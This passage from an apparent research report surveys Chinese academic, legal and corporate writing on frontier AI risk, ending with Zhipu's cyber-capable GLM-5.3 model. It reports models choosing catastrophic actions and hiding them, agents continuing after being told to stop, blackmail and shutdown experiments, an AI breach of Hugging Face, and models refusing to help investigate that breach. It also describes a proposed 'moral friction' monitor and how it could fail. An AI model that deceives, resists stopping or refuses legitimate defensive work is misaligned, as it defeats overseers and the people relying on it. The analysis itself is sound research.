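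The next step was to score each risk from 1 to 9 on five points and combine the scores:

- Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- Probability = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

A table then converts the impact and probability scores into a high, medium or low risk. The worked example is a search engine's chatbot that answered questions about prescription drugs. Experts judged that 22% of its answers could lead to serious harm or death. The chatbot scores 9 for impact and 7.2 for probability, which makes it a high risk.

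The formula works reasonably well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would handle deception badly. Well-hidden risks score low on discoverability, so a model that concealed its aims well would get a lower probability score. Exploitability measures how easily a person can take advantage of a flaw, which makes little sense if the AI system is acting by itself. If a model's escape scored 9 for damage and affected users and 1 for everything else, its impact would be 9 and its probability 1, which the table rates as medium.

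Jia and colleagues avoid this result by leaving out catastrophic risks. They write that such risks combine very low probability with very high impact and deep uncertainty, and need a separate assessment by specialists. That is a sensible reason to exclude them from this formula. But Jia and colleagues only mention catastrophic risks, without specifying who should assess them or how.

The article also justifies the three-level scale by saying that language models still run in controlled environments and behave predictably. That claim was already doubtful when the article was revised in September 2025, after the shutdown and blackmail experiments. It became harder to defend after the OpenAI model breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

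The choice of cases partly explains the gap. The cases end in December 2024, before much of the best-known evidence on deception appeared. Drawing on actual incidents keeps the taxonomy close to problems people have encountered, but it also means that a danger tends to enter the taxonomy only after it has caused harm.

The article draws almost entirely on foreign or English-language literature. The team searched Scopus, Web of Science and the preprint archive arXiv with English keywords and selected 219 works. Of the 48 references in the published article, only the CAC's *Interim Measures* for generative AI is in Chinese. The references include Western work on catastrophic risk, such as Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's paper on existential risk and Roman Yampolskiy's on how AI could become dangerous. Jia and colleagues cite both among studies of the technical causes of risk but don't discuss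 the catastrophes these papers describe.

The article's recommendations are more practical. It calls for systems used in medicine and law to check their answers against authoritative sources in real time, and for models that can operate other software to have strict permissions and monitoring for unusual behaviour. These controls might also help contain an agent acting against its user's wishes. For the whole industry, the article proposes a national platform for content filtering, risk detection and compliance audits.

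### Alignment, images and agents

The other three articles show how widely the subject has spread. *Survey on Value Alignment Evaluation of AI Large Language Models* (Pu, He and Zhao, 2025), published in a library-science journal, reviews ways to test whether a model's behaviour matches human values. It groups the measures under four headings, including helpfulness and honesty, and covers question sets, games and red-team attacks. The games are the most relevant to loss of control because they can reward a model for lying.

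In a 31-page article in the *Journal of Image and Graphics*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) survey the safety of models that handle images as well as text. The researchers come from at least eight institutions.

In March 2026, the magazine of the China Computer Federation, the main professional body for Chinese computer scientists, published *面向可信的群体智能与AI智能体* ("Towards trustworthy swarm intelligence and AI agents") by Yan, Xie and colleagues. The article compares swarms, which consist of many simple units that follow local rules, like ants looking for food, with AI agents, which can reason, plan and use tools. It takes its definition of an agent from a Google white paper.

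Yan and colleagues describe a swarm as having no central controller and continuing to work when some members fail. Both properties are useful in a fleet of rescue drones, but they would be a problem in a group of agents doing something harmful, because there would be no single machine to switch off.

### Which results appear in English

Chinese researchers' English-language papers are very different. Concordia AI selected seven technical safety papers from the first quarter of 2025, all with English titles. They include a method for separating legitimate from dangerous chemistry questions and two proposals for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisor. In another, a team with members from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 models in situations such as war. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without a malicious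 prompt and then tried to hide them.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a broader set of tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, followed a year later. It evaluated 22 Chinese and foreign models on 94 kinds of risk, including loss of control and self-replication. Nearly all the models did well on ordinary harmful content and worse on agents' autonomy, dangerous science and existential risks. In agent tasks, some models kept pursuing a goal after humans told them to stop.

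Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had longer to train models against familiar kinds of harmful content. Chinese regulation gives companies another reason to concentrate on content, but it can't be the whole explanation, because American models showed the same pattern. Tong and colleagues also present their own evidence on loss of control, which neither Jiang and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues do.

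Publication speed probably affects whether researchers write in Chinese or English. The *Journal of Computer Research and Development* received Jiang and colleagues' survey in April 2024 and published it 16 months later, in August 2025. Jia and colleagues submitted their article in June 2025, and the final version appeared in the second issue of 2026. A preprint can be online within days, a great advantage when an experiment tests a model that its developer may soon replace. A paper in English also reaches foreign readers and reviewers, and many of the researchers who work on the same problems.

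A Chinese journal is a better choice for an author who wants to reach officials, engineers and students in China. Two Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting projects funded Jia and colleagues, one on national regulation of large models and one on compliance in Guangdong province. Their sponsors needed a classification and a list of recommendations in Chinese, and a new result about deception would have been less immediately useful.

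*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of model and agent safety led from Fudan University, is in English and had reached its sixth version by April 2026. Some Chinese-language technical commentary does discuss frontier risk. After TC260 issued its first framework, the journal *China Information Security* published four expert commentaries on it. Concordia AI reports that one drew attention to the provisions on loss of human control, while another, from the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. These commentaries are useful evidence of what experts noticed in an official document, but they don't supply the missing tests.

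### One group in two languages

An alignment group at Peking University publishes in both Chinese and English, so the two can be compared. The group's *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a Chinese overview written for a conference tutorial. It sets four goals for alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It also divides the field into "forward" alignment, which means training a system to be aligned, and "backward" alignment, which means checking and governing the result.

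The Chinese text mainly summarizes earlier English work. It is presented as beginner-friendly and refers readers to the group's English survey for fuller discussion. That survey was first posted in 2023 and accepted by the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. A foreign reader who knew only the English version would therefore miss little of the group's thinking on alignment.

The summary includes frontier risk. It opens with the danger of failed alignment and quotes the 2023 statement by AI experts and public figures that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. For a student who reads technical English slowly, a short Chinese introduction may be more useful than a long English survey. Jia and colleagues' article, by contrast, presented a new collection of cases and a new scoring method for Chinese policymakers. A foreign reader who assumed that Chinese journals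 only repeat English research would miss this work.

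## Articles in law, international relations and philosophy journals

Some Chinese scholars of law, international relations and philosophy argue about extreme risks from AI more directly than most Chinese engineers do. They ask whether the government should be able to halt a dangerous project, whether AI needs something like nuclear arms control, and whether people could make a contract with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Most of them rely on foreign scientists' accounts of the danger and argue about how to respond. Their articles are unusual in these fields, where a typical article on AI is about data, liability or generated content.

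### A power to halt dangerous AI

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), has made the best-known proposal for a single AI law, in a journal essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025. He describes China's AI rules as a patchwork of broad principles, single-sector rules and low-ranking regulations, with weak enforcement and unclear authority. His proposed law would cover AI systems from design to retirement. He rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, and he thinks a law would also give China more influence over global rules.

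Zhou argues that after passing that law, China should add a "safety valve" allowing the State Council, China's cabinet, to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. His reason is the risk of losing control of AI, for which he relies on leading AI scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. Most of the essay is about ordinary regulation.

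The power would cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public, which the Interim Measures on generative AI exempt. Setting the conditions for its use would be difficult. Allowing the State Council to act only after a disaster would be too late, but allowing it to act after a failed safety test would require somebody to write the test and make companies take it.

To suspend a project, the State Council would also have to know what laboratories were doing. Two of Zhou's other projects could help with that. In an article on the computing industry, Zhou Hui and Yan Wenguang (2025) call computing power an important tool for regulating AI, though they deal mainly with funding, supply chains, monopolies and technical standards. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so officials could use records of both to find them. Zhou also leads a group of scholars that drafts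 a "model" AI law. The third version of the draft, which AI Safety in China covered in spring 2025, protects whistleblowers who report serious dangers or deliberately distorted safety assessments.

Zhou acknowledges that China's lawyers don't agree on the need for a comprehensive law. He also contributed to a 2024 symposium, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), whose editor called faster legislation the mainstream academic view but added that scholars still disputed the law's aims, structure and rules. The two accounts may be compatible, since scholars can favour a law in general and still oppose every available draft.

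Some object to legislating now at all. Li Feng (2025), in *Constructing Harmonious and Orderly Social Relations in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that existing law can still interpret and regulate AI in basic respects, while technical progress makes the need for new legislation uncertain. A commentary from Fudan University's AI governance centre warns that a rushed law may fail to keep up with the technology. Chen Jidong (2026) put the same worry into a title, *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*

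These objections are stronger against detailed rules than against Zhou's safety valve. A rule about how to label chatbot output may be out of date in two years, but a power to suspend dangerous projects doesn't depend on how the next model works. Existing law is also better at dealing with harm after the event than at preventing it. A court can compensate someone rejected by a biased hiring system, but it couldn't do much after the kind of accident Zhou has in mind.

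### Designing for an AI "Chernobyl"

In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng Chunlu (2025) asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl", an accident as extreme in its field as the 1986 reactor disaster. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, is more interested in designing AI for the worst case than in suspending projects, which doesn't make them safer.

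Weng describes ordinary risk control as having two stages. Officials watch a risk develop (process), then choose measures according to the harm they expect (outcome). Weng thinks this approach pays too little attention to who or what creates the risk and ignores what happens after the harm has occurred. He therefore adds a stage at each end, making the sequence agent, process, outcome, process. Each link between neighbouring stages has its own design standard.

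| Link | Standard | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to process | Transparency | Outside audits that don't expose source code; systems that show what they are about to do and why; records that trace data from collection to deletion |
| Process to outcome | Prevention | Safety limits that adjust to conditions; physical cut-offs; backups that work in different ways |
| Outcome to process | Interruption | Limits on energy use; payments for harm by earlier systems; protection of human work |

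Weng uses "interruption" to mean stopping harm from passing to later generations, not an off switch. Most of the discussion concerns social effects, and Weng suggests standards for how many restaurant dishes should involve human labour.

As a preventive measure, Weng wants important AI systems to have a physical cut-off that doesn't depend on their software, like a circuit breaker. Models that can write code by themselves would be audited monthly, and developers would be liable for life for extreme accidents. If any region detected an extreme risk, authorities could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until those systems had passed a safety assessment.

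These measures rest on Weng's rule that designers should treat AI's escape from human control as certain, not as a small probability. CAICT, by contrast, moved loss of control down its ranking because it judged the likelihood low. Weng's rule makes sense for an engineer designing a dam for a flood that may not come for centuries, but it works less well for a government with a limited budget, which has no way to choose between catastrophes if it treats every imaginable one as certain.

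The proposals also vary in quality. A cut-off would work on a system in one data centre but not on one that had copied itself elsewhere. Nearly all leading models can write code, so the monthly audits would cover most of the industry. A global freeze would need an authority that doesn't exist, and it could do serious harm if hospitals relied on the frozen functions. Still, an inspector could check whether a company had installed a cut-off, so Weng reaches the top level of depth on loss of control, unlike CAICT's January report.

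Weng takes his theory of loss of control from foreign writers. He cites Nick Bostrom on machines that improve themselves beyond human control, and Dario Amodei and colleagues on a cleaning robot that pursues a badly specified goal. His own examples are mostly reliability failures, such as driverless cars that misread signs and medical systems that give wrong diagnoses. Under the same heading of technical loss of control (技术失控), he cites a Chinese law scholar's warning that foreign chatbots could spread ideology and threaten China's digital sovereignty, a concern close to content security.

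Weng ends with an idea from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels. People in a few vital jobs would live entirely apart from AI, so that it could never learn how they think. He admits this sounds like science fiction.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Weng draws on a nuclear accident, and other writers on nuclear arms control. Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to control advanced AI much as they control nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison also drew on the history of arms control in 2023, and that July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an AI regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

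Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think it is a mistake to compare AI to nuclear technology. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) identify two errors behind the comparison. The first, the "disruptive technology" error, is to assume that nuclear technology and AI are alike because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. Su and Jia fear that the comparison turns AI into a security issue, discourages developers from sharing open-source models and draws money away from whatever technology comes next.

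The second is the "Cold War" error of treating China's rivalry with the United States like the Soviet Union's. The Cold War rivals had few economic ties and competed for global dominance, whereas China and the United States depend on each other's trade and supply chains, and many other countries matter too. Su and Jia blame this thinking for the American export controls of January 2025, and cite DeepSeek's open models as evidence that such controls can't work. They also suspect that some American hawks use the analogy deliberately to win support for a harder line on China.

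Su and Jia compare the technologies on three points. A defender of the analogy could reply to each of them.

| Point | Su and Jia's contrast | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Nuclear work is concentrated and has limited uses; AI depends on openness and spreads easily | Training the most capable models still takes scarce chips and huge data centres |
| Risk | Nuclear dangers are known, even if regulators don't know where they are; nobody can predict AI's dangers | Not knowing how bad the worst outcome could be is a reason for more caution |
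| Control | Nuclear technology needs a central authority; AI has many overlapping rules and institutions | Most AI can have flexible rules while a few very dangerous models have strict ones |

Su and Jia concede part of the first reply. They recommend controlling the components that allow AI to spread rather than its final uses, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

Su and Jia also make the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons look weaker than it need be. They compare the effects of nuclear proliferation on people and nature with AI's risks of fake news and manipulated opinion. A defender of the comparison would choose engineered diseases or an AI that people couldn't stop, which would make it look much less absurd. Su and Jia note that nuclear controls developed after frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis, while AI has had no comparable crisis. But the point of learning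 from history is to avoid needing another crisis. If China and the United States are less hostile than the Cold War rivals were, they should find it easier to reach an agreement.

The defender of the comparison with nuclear weapons has less to say about copying. A company can put a model online for anyone to download, which nobody can do with uranium, and it cannot then take the model back. This is a serious objection to treating models already in circulation like warheads, but also an argument for testing new ones before release.

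Su and Jia's article is about competition between states and the spread of technology. It is not about loss of control, and its argument does not depend on that risk. Su and Jia call for calmer public communication, open policymaking and international cooperation that includes more than the great powers.

In a February 2025 essay summarised by AI Safety in China, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda and that China needed an institution to coordinate safety work. Two months later, Lu told an audience at Alibaba that China and the United States both had an interest in keeping advanced AI away from irresponsible actors, which is the basic idea of non-proliferation. Lu cited the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao as well as Geoffrey Hinton, so the warning doesn't rest only on foreign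 sources. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a leading national security think tank, also warned of losing control over self-learning systems, but AI Safety in China reports that Li used António Guterres's comparison with pandemics.

### Biological weapons

Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has written a long journal essay on AI and biological safety. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Xiao warns that AI can make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material, especially when someone has retrained a model to remove its safeguards. The summary covers severe misuse but does not mention loss of control.

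Xiao's main criticism is that international law has no binding treaty on AI and biology, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to verify compliance. Rivalry between great powers makes cooperation harder, and developing countries struggle to access important biological databases. Xiao wants stronger cooperation through the United Nations. She also expects AI to improve early warning of outbreaks and decisions in an emergency.

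Better access to databases might conflict with the first concern, since information that helps a public health laboratory could also help someone design a pathogen. Screening users would ease the problem, but someone would have to decide which users to trust.

In a March 2025 article, researchers at a think tank under China's science ministry recommended a list of dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, and a register of the institutions and people who work with them, according to AI Safety in China. The dangers they named included new toxins, pathogens optimised to spread and attacks on the software that drug manufacturers use. Regulators could use the register to decide which laboratories to inspect and train, but not to catch a terrorist working in secret.

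### Contracts with a superintelligence

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai writes directly about superintelligence. Its 2025 report, *Superintelligence: Minority Report*, argued that the problem was moving from imagination to reality and outlined technical, philosophical and ethical responses. The sequel, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues' *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), came out for the World AI Conference in July 2026 and develops the ethical responses.

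Yang and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be a break with earlier AI, not just a stronger version of it. They call the resulting danger 存在论风险. "Ontological risk" is a closer translation than "existential risk", because they mean a change in how people exist, whether or not anybody dies. They also call it "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people always live inside shared spaces, from the bond between mother and child to whole nations.

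The paper's main example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide. His father has sued Google. The case is grave, but it involves an existing product and a vulnerable user and doesn't show what a superintelligence would do, so it belongs under reliability and social effects.

The proposed remedy is a contract between humans and machines that both sides keep revising. A monitor looks for "moral friction" by comparing the working model with a reference model. For each piece of text, it calculates how badly each model predicted what came next, using a measure called loss, and adds up the differences:

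friction = sum of (loss of working model − loss of reference model)

If the working model gave the next word a 10% chance and the reference model gave it 50%, that word adds the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6, to the total. When the total passes a set threshold, the system stops and sends the case for review.

The next step deals with conflicting duties, such as breaking down a door to save someone and respecting private property. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a system that accepted both duties as absolute could justify anything. Yang and colleagues use a four-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. The system marks the conflict as "both", isolates it and describes it in plain language to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's decision becomes a new rule.

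The logic is sensible, but the friction measure detects surprise rather than moral difficulty. An innocent request in an unfamiliar dialect might score high, and a well-written blackmail letter might score low because the model had seen many like it. The scheme also relies on the system stopping when it should, and people worry that a superintelligence would refuse to stop.

Yang and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey weaker humans, but might keep a contract it had helped to write. They therefore propose that each superintelligence and each person have an equal vote on revisions to the contract. This is hard to reconcile with their promise that humans keep the final say, and an AI that could copy itself a billion times might win every vote.

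More usefully, Yang and colleagues suggest matching the response to how far a risk has progressed, starting with ethical guidance and ending with law. The idea comes from an ancient Chinese story in which the physician Bian Que warns a ruler three times about an illness that is easy to treat at first, but the ruler ignores him until it has reached the bone marrow. CAICT's January report had no intermediate steps between today's experiments and a distant catastrophe. The Fudan report includes them, but it doesn't give the signs a regulator would need to judge which stage AI had reached.

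The Fudan group relies heavily on foreign scientists. It proposes an "ethicist AI" that would settle disputes and call the parties together to revise the contract, in response to Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI". The group also cites Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai AI Lab director, for the view that AGI is not far off.

### Sceptics of extreme risk

In *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), published in a Hong Kong journal, Zhejiang University law professor Sun Xiaoxia (2026) argues that "risk anxiety" should not lead the drafting of China's AI law. Sun says people tend to treat bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence as if they were all bound to arrive at once, and calls this a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging several events together more likely than one of them alone.

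The mathematics is right, but it doesn't settle the policy question. If five independent risks each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one happens is about 41%. A regulator has to prepare for that 41% chance. Someone who lists five dangers isn't claiming that they will all happen together, just as a person with fire and flood insurance doesn't expect both at once.

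Sun's own theory is more persuasive. It splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into *neng* (能), the ability to do things, and *zhi* (智), the ability to understand and judge. Sun argues that today's AI is dangerous because it has much more *neng* than *zhi*, and that the danger depends on the task. A model whose decisions can't be explained may be fine in a game but not in a hospital or a court. Sun would therefore regulate AI according to its ability, its judgement and its use.

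This theory leaves more room for concern about loss of control than Sun's remarks about anxiety suggest. An agent that can break into computers but can't judge when it shouldn't clearly has more ability than judgement. Sun also criticises the EU's approach because it might regulate too little once systems become highly autonomous. Sun is therefore sceptical about letting worries about superintelligence shape the whole law, but not about controlling powerful agents.

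Su and Jia object instead that talk of superintelligence and doomsday distracts from present problems. They observe that public fear of AI has come from experts' warnings rather than from disasters, and they want experts to separate short-term from long-term risks. They cite in support an English-language article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, although its title refers to "bridging" near- and long-term concerns. Testing whether an agent obeys an order to stop, for example, would address both kinds of concern.

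### What these fields usually publish

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) are more typical of Chinese scholarship than the articles above. In *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), they start from data privacy, transparent algorithms and liability, compare China with the EU, and warn that treating too much as a security problem could harm innovation. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian (2025) sort the risks of generative AI into five layers: inputs, technology, content, industry and wider development. Shen Wei and a co-author (2025) examine how international and domestic AI law affect each other.

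Articles on catastrophe are rare in Weng's bibliography, which also includes work on automated investment advice, software that helps judges with sentencing, discrimination by algorithms and AI's use of electricity.

### Influence on policy

An author's position is the easiest evidence of influence to find, but it is weak evidence. Zhou works at a major state academy, but his model law is not a government draft, and its proposed licences for high-risk AI have not become national law. He and Zhang Linghan, who led a rival draft, wrote an article for the American journal *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China, the article recommended more caution with frontier models because misuse of open-source ones could create "extreme risks". This shows some agreement between lawyers and industry but doesn't commit either company to anything.

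State funding is also a poor guide to official views. The National Social Science Fund supported Weng's article on an AI Chernobyl, Su and Jia's criticism of the nuclear analogy, and Xu and Zhang's warning about too much security, and officials are unlikely to have endorsed all three.

Shared wording can also wrongly suggest that an article influenced policy. Xi Jinping has long used Weng's phrase "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) to mean preparing for the worst, so Weng, a student at the party's own school, probably took it from the leadership. Lu's call for a coordinating safety institution in February 2025 could not have prompted the creation of China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, which already had a website that month.

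The idea of an emergency halt has reached the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The conference's November 2025 report proposed international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting deployment when experts identify a catastrophic risk. But AI Safety in China found that official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who co-led the report, later discussed superintelligence with a commentator from the party newspaper *People's Daily*. China Daily published excerpts of the discussion as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

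The case for some kind of AI law has more support. In December 2025, Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, used an article in the party's legal newspaper to call for progress on legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). By June 2026, Sun was writing that China would move ahead with drafting. If an official draft lets the State Council suspend AI development, that would be the first good evidence that Zhou's argument, or one like it, had reached the drafters.

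## Company white papers and blogs

Until China has a law like the one Zhou Hui proposes, a company that builds a dangerous model will mostly decide for itself whether to hold it back. Zhipu faced that decision in August 2026, when one of its models turned out to be much better at hacking than the company had expected. Its announcements about that model are among the most concrete things a Chinese company has written on a frontier risk. The white papers of China's telecoms and security firms are far longer but contain almost nothing about frontier risks. They deal mainly with protecting data and blocking forbidden output, often using products that the firms sell.

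### The Unicom white paper

In July 2025 the state telecoms operator China Unicom and 11 partners, including Huawei, Baidu and the security firms 360 and Qi An Xin, published a white paper on AI safety governance. 中国联通's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025) groups risks under infrastructure, data, models and applications. The risk chapter breaks down into 36 items, which fall into these classes:

| Risk class | Items | Examples |
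|---|---|---|
| Content security | 4 | Outputs that violate core values; fake news |
| Data and system security | 16 | Stolen models, poisoned training data, tampered hardware |
| Reliability and social effects | 11 | False answers, surgical errors, emotional dependence on chatbots |
| Severe misuse | 0 | |
| Loss of control | 0 | |
| No single class | 5 | Robots, which raise problems of privacy, injury and legal liability together |

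Two of the four content items concern false information and could count as social effects instead. No item could reasonably be classed as frontier risk, though one passage comes close. It describes the risk that an attack or feedback from an agent's surroundings may cause its decisions to drift from its original goal. This counts as a mention of loss of control, but the document doesn't discuss whether anyone could stop the agent.

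One of the white paper's remedies for agents, "safety blocking" (安全阻断), consists of advice to users to protect their privacy and beware of outside agents that ask for too much data, although the name suggests an emergency stop. The clearest stopping mechanism in the white paper is for surgical robots, where sensors track the robot's arm and the system brakes automatically if the arm moves beyond a set limit. The word 失控 ("out of control") appears only in connection with a service robot.

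The paper lists the principles of TC260's first framework but leaves out two risks the framework included, weapons misuse and AI beyond human control. It also urges lawmakers to prepare early for "major" AI safety problems that may arise, without naming any.

In the Unicom white paper, "alignment" (对齐) means retraining a model with human feedback so that the values in its output match human values. Unicom's own alignment work starts from an analysis of political, ethical and violent content. Engineers could use similar training to make an agent accept an order to stop, but the white paper applies it to the content of a model's output.

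### Remedies for sale

The longest chapter (pages 51 to 70) consists of case studies. Eight of the 12 authoring organisations use it to present their own systems.

360 offers a content filter that sorts every question before a chatbot sees it. The filter refuses questions that cross a red line, sends sensitive ones to a separate model that writes a safe reply, and passes only harmless ones to the main model. It then checks the answer and cuts it off if it breaks the rules. Huawei sells a method of scrambling a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that an intruder can't copy them from memory. The server maker xFusion spends most of its section on what its all-in-one AI machine can do for a business and discusses safety only in the last paragraph.

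Unicom sells a testing and correction service. Its test set has over a million items in five categories and 31 subcategories, and Unicom says it strictly follows the April 2025 standard for generative AI. A company that buys the service therefore gets help with the content assessment it needs to pass before launch.

The product descriptions contain little evidence that the products work. Unicom says its test set has a "high attack success rate" but doesn't give the rate. Zhejiang University gives more detail about its testing platform, which found 26 software flaws in a rail transport system, seven of them high-risk. The university also tested 16 large models for the internet regulator, but the white paper doesn't include the results.

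It is reasonable for a security company to write about security products, and the preceding chapter gives plenty of advice that doesn't require buying anything, such as keeping at least three copies of important data on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another place. But what customers will pay for probably influences which risks a white paper like this covers. Banks and hospitals want to prevent leaks, and chatbot companies want regulatory approval. Nobody in China yet has to buy a test of whether an agent resists shutdown. If regulators required one, the same firms would probably be selling it and publishing white papers about it within a year.

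### China Telecom on agents

China Telecom led a white paper on AI agents, released during national cybersecurity week in September 2025. Its partners included Huawei, Ant Group, two universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to an English summary by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of the partners (*First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance*, 2025), the paper describes risks at four stages of an agent's work: perceiving its environment, planning, learning and remembering, and carrying out tasks. It proposes 33 measures against these risks and divides responsibility among the organisations involved.

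TC260 used almost the same four stages in its agent report the following spring. This may be a sign that company white papers feed into standards, but the division is obvious and could have come from earlier research in both cases.

In Li Qiang's glossary, "behavioural" loss of control means that an agent departs from its preset course. The definition comes from a 2025 white paper on agents, probably this one. It reaches the level of discussion because it names causes, such as a badly matched objective. But it doesn't require that people have lost the ability to intervene, so most cases that fit it belong under reliability.

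The English summary gives the number of measures but doesn't mention loss of control of any kind, so its readers would miss the one term that bears on frontier risk. A Chinese reader who saw only that term might overestimate how extreme the danger was.

### Platform companies

Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group develop AI and run large online platforms. Their safety work also leans towards security and content. According to ChinAI, a report by Tencent's research institute on the security and ethics of large models highlighted ten vulnerabilities listed by OWASP, an international software security project. CAICT's researchers later cited the same list. Most of its entries concern attacks or leaks, such as poisoned data and hidden instructions. One, "excessive agency", means giving a system more permissions or independence than its task requires. Fixing excessive agency would also help against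 loss of control, even if a company only wanted to stop a customer service bot from issuing refunds.

Ant Group and Alibaba worked with CAICT to develop the tests run on DeepSeek's R1 and those in *Chinese SafetyQA*. Both sets mainly concern content security, so a model could do well on them and still help with a cyberattack.

### Zhipu and the delayed weights

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company kept the base model of GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and focused on the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to the English model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". 光子星球's *实测GLM-5.3* (2026) ("Testing GLM-5.3") quotes the same admission from Zhipu's Chinese blog.

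The card gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding security flaws but was well behind them at turning flaws into attacks, though its attack skills had improved fastest. Its other abilities were less remarkable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it trailed older Claude and Grok models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A regulator who chose models for security testing by their general knowledge scores could have missed GLM-5.3.

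The Chinese and English accounts differ on which model GLM-5.3 beat. The card gives 83.8% as the score of Fable 5, Anthropic's public model with safeguards. 光子星球 and 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* ("GLM-5.3 focuses on coding and cybersecurity"), give it as the score of Mythos 5. A Chinese reader could conclude that an open model had overtaken Mythos 5, the version Anthropic restricts.

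Zhipu first offered GLM-5.3 through its own coding tools and held back the weights, which would let anyone run and modify the model. 杨 (2026) reported in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* ("Zhipu releases GLM-5.3") that Zhipu promised to release the weights within two weeks, after hardening the model to make it as hard as possible to use for attack while keeping it useful for defence. The weights came out on 28 August. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

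More work on safeguards was justified, because CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop cyberattacks. But strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. After the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, American models refused to help investigate the breach, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

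Zhipu said it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model while it works and trains it to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work well on Zhipu's own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can weaken it. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged in an English post on X that it couldn't control how people modified the model after release. The Chinese news reports by 杨 and the technology site IT之家 leave this out.

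Zhipu could still have shown how much the two weeks of hardening achieved, for example by publishing how often the model refused to write an attack before and after. But the card has no safety results. Its CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are the same ones the Chinese press reported on 14 August, before the hardening was complete, so readers can't tell how much Zhipu reduced the model's ability to attack, if it did.

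The licence also requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before it offers the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) ("Zhipu opens GLM-5.3's weights"). This condition has some value, because a large cloud company could spread a dangerous model to millions of users. But it exempts every small company and is unlikely to cover criminal gangs.

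The Chinese coverage gives more detail on defence. 吕 reports that Zhipu worked with more than ten security teams, including Tsinghua University, Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, and began submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases. The English card mentions neither the partners nor the flaws. The figures are impressive evidence of what the model can do, but they also show the risk, since a list of unrepaired flaws would be just as useful to an attacker.

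### Reward hacking and limits on cyberattacks

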